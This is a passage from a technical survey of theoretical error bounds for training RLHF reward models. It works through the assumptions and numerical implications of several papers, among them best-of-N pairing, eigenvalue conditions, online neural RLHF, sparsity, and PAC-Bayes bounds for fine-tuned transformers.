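The next table uses this formula. The first two percentage columns show how often the better response wins, and the last shows how often both responses in a pair come from the worse half of the base model's output.

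| N | 90th percentile against the median | 60th percentile against the median | Pairs from the worse half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 55% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 85% | 63% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 98% | 78% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 99.99% | 94% | 0.0008% |

A larger N widens the margins but leaves poor responses almost unconnected to each other. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the bottleneck. They also suggest choosing a base model that often produces responses between the ones most important to compare, because the difference between two responses in the formula is larger when more responses fall between them.

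The reward range also depends on N, even though the preferences stay the same as N changes. A response that beats only one in a thousand of the base model's responses and one that beats nearly all of them differ in reward by 6.9 when N = 2 and by 48 when N = 8. With R_max = 48, the slope constant is about 10²¹.

In practice the loser is usually either a random pick from the same N candidates or the worst of them. If the judge is perfect, the loser is never the better response, and in an unbounded class the fitted scores diverge even with infinite data. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fitted rewards approach those of the independent version as N grows, but they assume a bounded, convex class. Networks of a fixed architecture don't form a convex class, since the average of two of them generally needs a larger network.

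### Bounds that do not count functions

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the SE-POPO team) aim to avoid any limit on the complexity of the reward class. They bound the distance between the fitted and true parameters by a term of order κ·√(k/n), where k is the number of parameters. This improves on an earlier result by Zhu and colleagues for non-linear rewards, which left an error that no amount of data could remove.

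Some limit on complexity remains, though. Chen and colleagues assume that the true parameters lie in a ball of known radius and that rewards, their gradients and their second derivatives are all bounded. Because the gradients are bounded, the covering argument for linear rewards also applies here, so the logarithm of the covering number is at most about k, up to logarithmic factors. The ball must also be small enough for the reward to be almost linear inside it.

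A more serious restriction is that every possible change in the parameters must alter the reward difference of some pair in the data. Formally, if g is the gradient of a pair's reward difference with respect to the parameters, the average of ggᵀ over the data must have a positive smallest eigenvalue. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound guarantees nothing when this eigenvalue is zero.

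It is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters, so a seven-billion-parameter network would need at least seven billion comparisons. In an ordinary transformer it is zero for any dataset, because an attention layer multiplies queries by keys. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights changes no output, so the gradient along that rescaling is zero for every input. The theorem can apply to a small head on a frozen network, but not to a transformer trained as a whole.

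They trained an 84-parameter reward model for HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, on 100 comparisons and then added 50 more. Choosing the extra comparisons to raise the smallest eigenvalue gave 96.4% accuracy, while choosing them at random gave 77.4%. This is good evidence for the selection rule on a small problem, but not for the bound itself. With 84 parameters, 150 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the theorem can't guarantee a typical error below 3.7 in a reward difference, because κ is never less than 4.

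Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, avoid counting functions by studying an online learner. Labellers compare responses from the current policy, which depends on the reward network, and the algorithm accounts for this dependence when it updates the reward. It draws fresh comparisons for every update, so it can't overfit a fixed dataset. Neither the size of the reward network nor the input dimension appears explicitly in the bound.

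The number of samples grows like ε^(−7/2), where ε is the target for the square of the remaining gap. To reduce the gap to 0.1, ε must be 0.01, which takes 10⁷ samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Most of these samples are single steps that need no human label. With the settings Gaur and colleagues choose, the number of labelled comparisons grows like ε^(−5/2), or 10⁵ in this example.

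Some error terms do not shrink with more samples. One is m^(−1/6)·D⁷, where m is the width and D the number of layers of the critic, the network that predicts future reward. Halving this term needs a critic 64 times as wide, and doubling the number of layers multiplies the term by 128. Ignoring constants, a critic with one layer would need a width of 10¹² to bring the term down to 0.01, and a critic with two layers would need a width of about 4 × 10²⁴.

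Gaur and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have bounded gradients. They also assume weak gradient domination, which means the gap to the best possible value is at most a constant times the length of the gradient, so gradient ascent can't stall at a poor solution. For deep networks, this assumption replaces the hardest part of the proof.

The gap is also measured in the training objective, not in value. This objective is, in effect, the average probability that the reward model gives to the labeller's choice, without the logarithm used in maximum likelihood. The true reward generally doesn't maximise it. If one response wins 60% of the time, a model that predicts 60% scores 0.52, but one that predicts 73% scores 0.546. The global optimum therefore exaggerates preferences as far as the reward range allows, so converging to it doesn't show that the learner has found the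 true reward.

### From these theorems to a fine-tuned transformer

The theorem of Sun and colleagues comes closest to covering a real reward model. It applies when a developer freezes a language model and trains a small network on its hidden states. Most developers instead fine-tune the whole model, so the hidden states depend on the same comparisons as the score. The theorem could still hold for the small network if the hidden states came from a model trained on separate data.

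Sun and colleagues' network must also be sparse. With s = 2, d = 10 and a = 1, the number of non-zero weights can grow only like n^(5/7)·log n, which is far below n, the number of comparisons, when n is large. Fine-tuning succeeds with billions of weights and perhaps tens of thousands of comparisons, so this result doesn't explain its success. The explanation presumably involves the pretrained starting point and the short training run.

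The theorems also make different assumptions about the optimiser. Luo et al. and Chen et al. analyse the exact maximiser of the likelihood. Sun et al. allow the training loss to exceed its global minimum by about as much as the final error bound. This assumption is more realistic, but a developer can't check it because nobody knows the global minimum for a deep network under Sun et al.'s constraints.

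All three theorems for fixed datasets assume independent comparisons, but real datasets reuse prompts. A single ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, all drawn from the same responses and judged by the same labeller. A safe correction is to average the loss within each prompt and let n be the number of prompts. With 36 pairs per prompt, this would make a 1/n bound 36 times larger but an n^(−1/7) bound only 1.7 times larger, because it shrinks much more slowly with n.

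A bound that depends on the trained network could be much tighter than one that holds for every smooth reward. Norm-based bounds use the size of the trained weights, and compression bounds use the network's description length, as in the weighted union bound. Luo and colleagues cite norm-based bounds for neural networks, but their own result depends on the number of weights and layers. To bring the compression bound on H² down to 0.01 with a million comparisons, a reward model with ten million 16-bit weights would have to be compressed from 160 million bits to about 7,200.

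PAC-Bayes bounds look more promising for fine-tuning, because they measure how far training has moved the weights. Suppose we add independent normal noise with standard deviation τ to every weight of the trained model. Compared with the same noise around the starting weights, the KL divergence is

‖w − w₀‖²/(2τ²),

where w₀ and w are the weights before and after training. This takes the place of log|R| in the Hellinger bound, provided that the noisy models on average fit the labels at least as well as the true reward does. The number of weights no longer matters.

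For Fu and colleagues' 33,000 pairs, plain gradient descent could move the weights by at most about 0.8. Guaranteeing an average H² of 0.01 requires a KL divergence of at most about 160. If the weights moved the full 0.8, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.044, nearly three times the typical size of a weight in a layer with 4,096 inputs, and the model would be unlikely to still work. If they moved only 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.003, about a fifth of a typical weight, would be enough. A developer could measure both the distance and how much noise the model tolerates, but the guarantee also requires the noisy models to fit the labels as well as the true reward, which is unknown.
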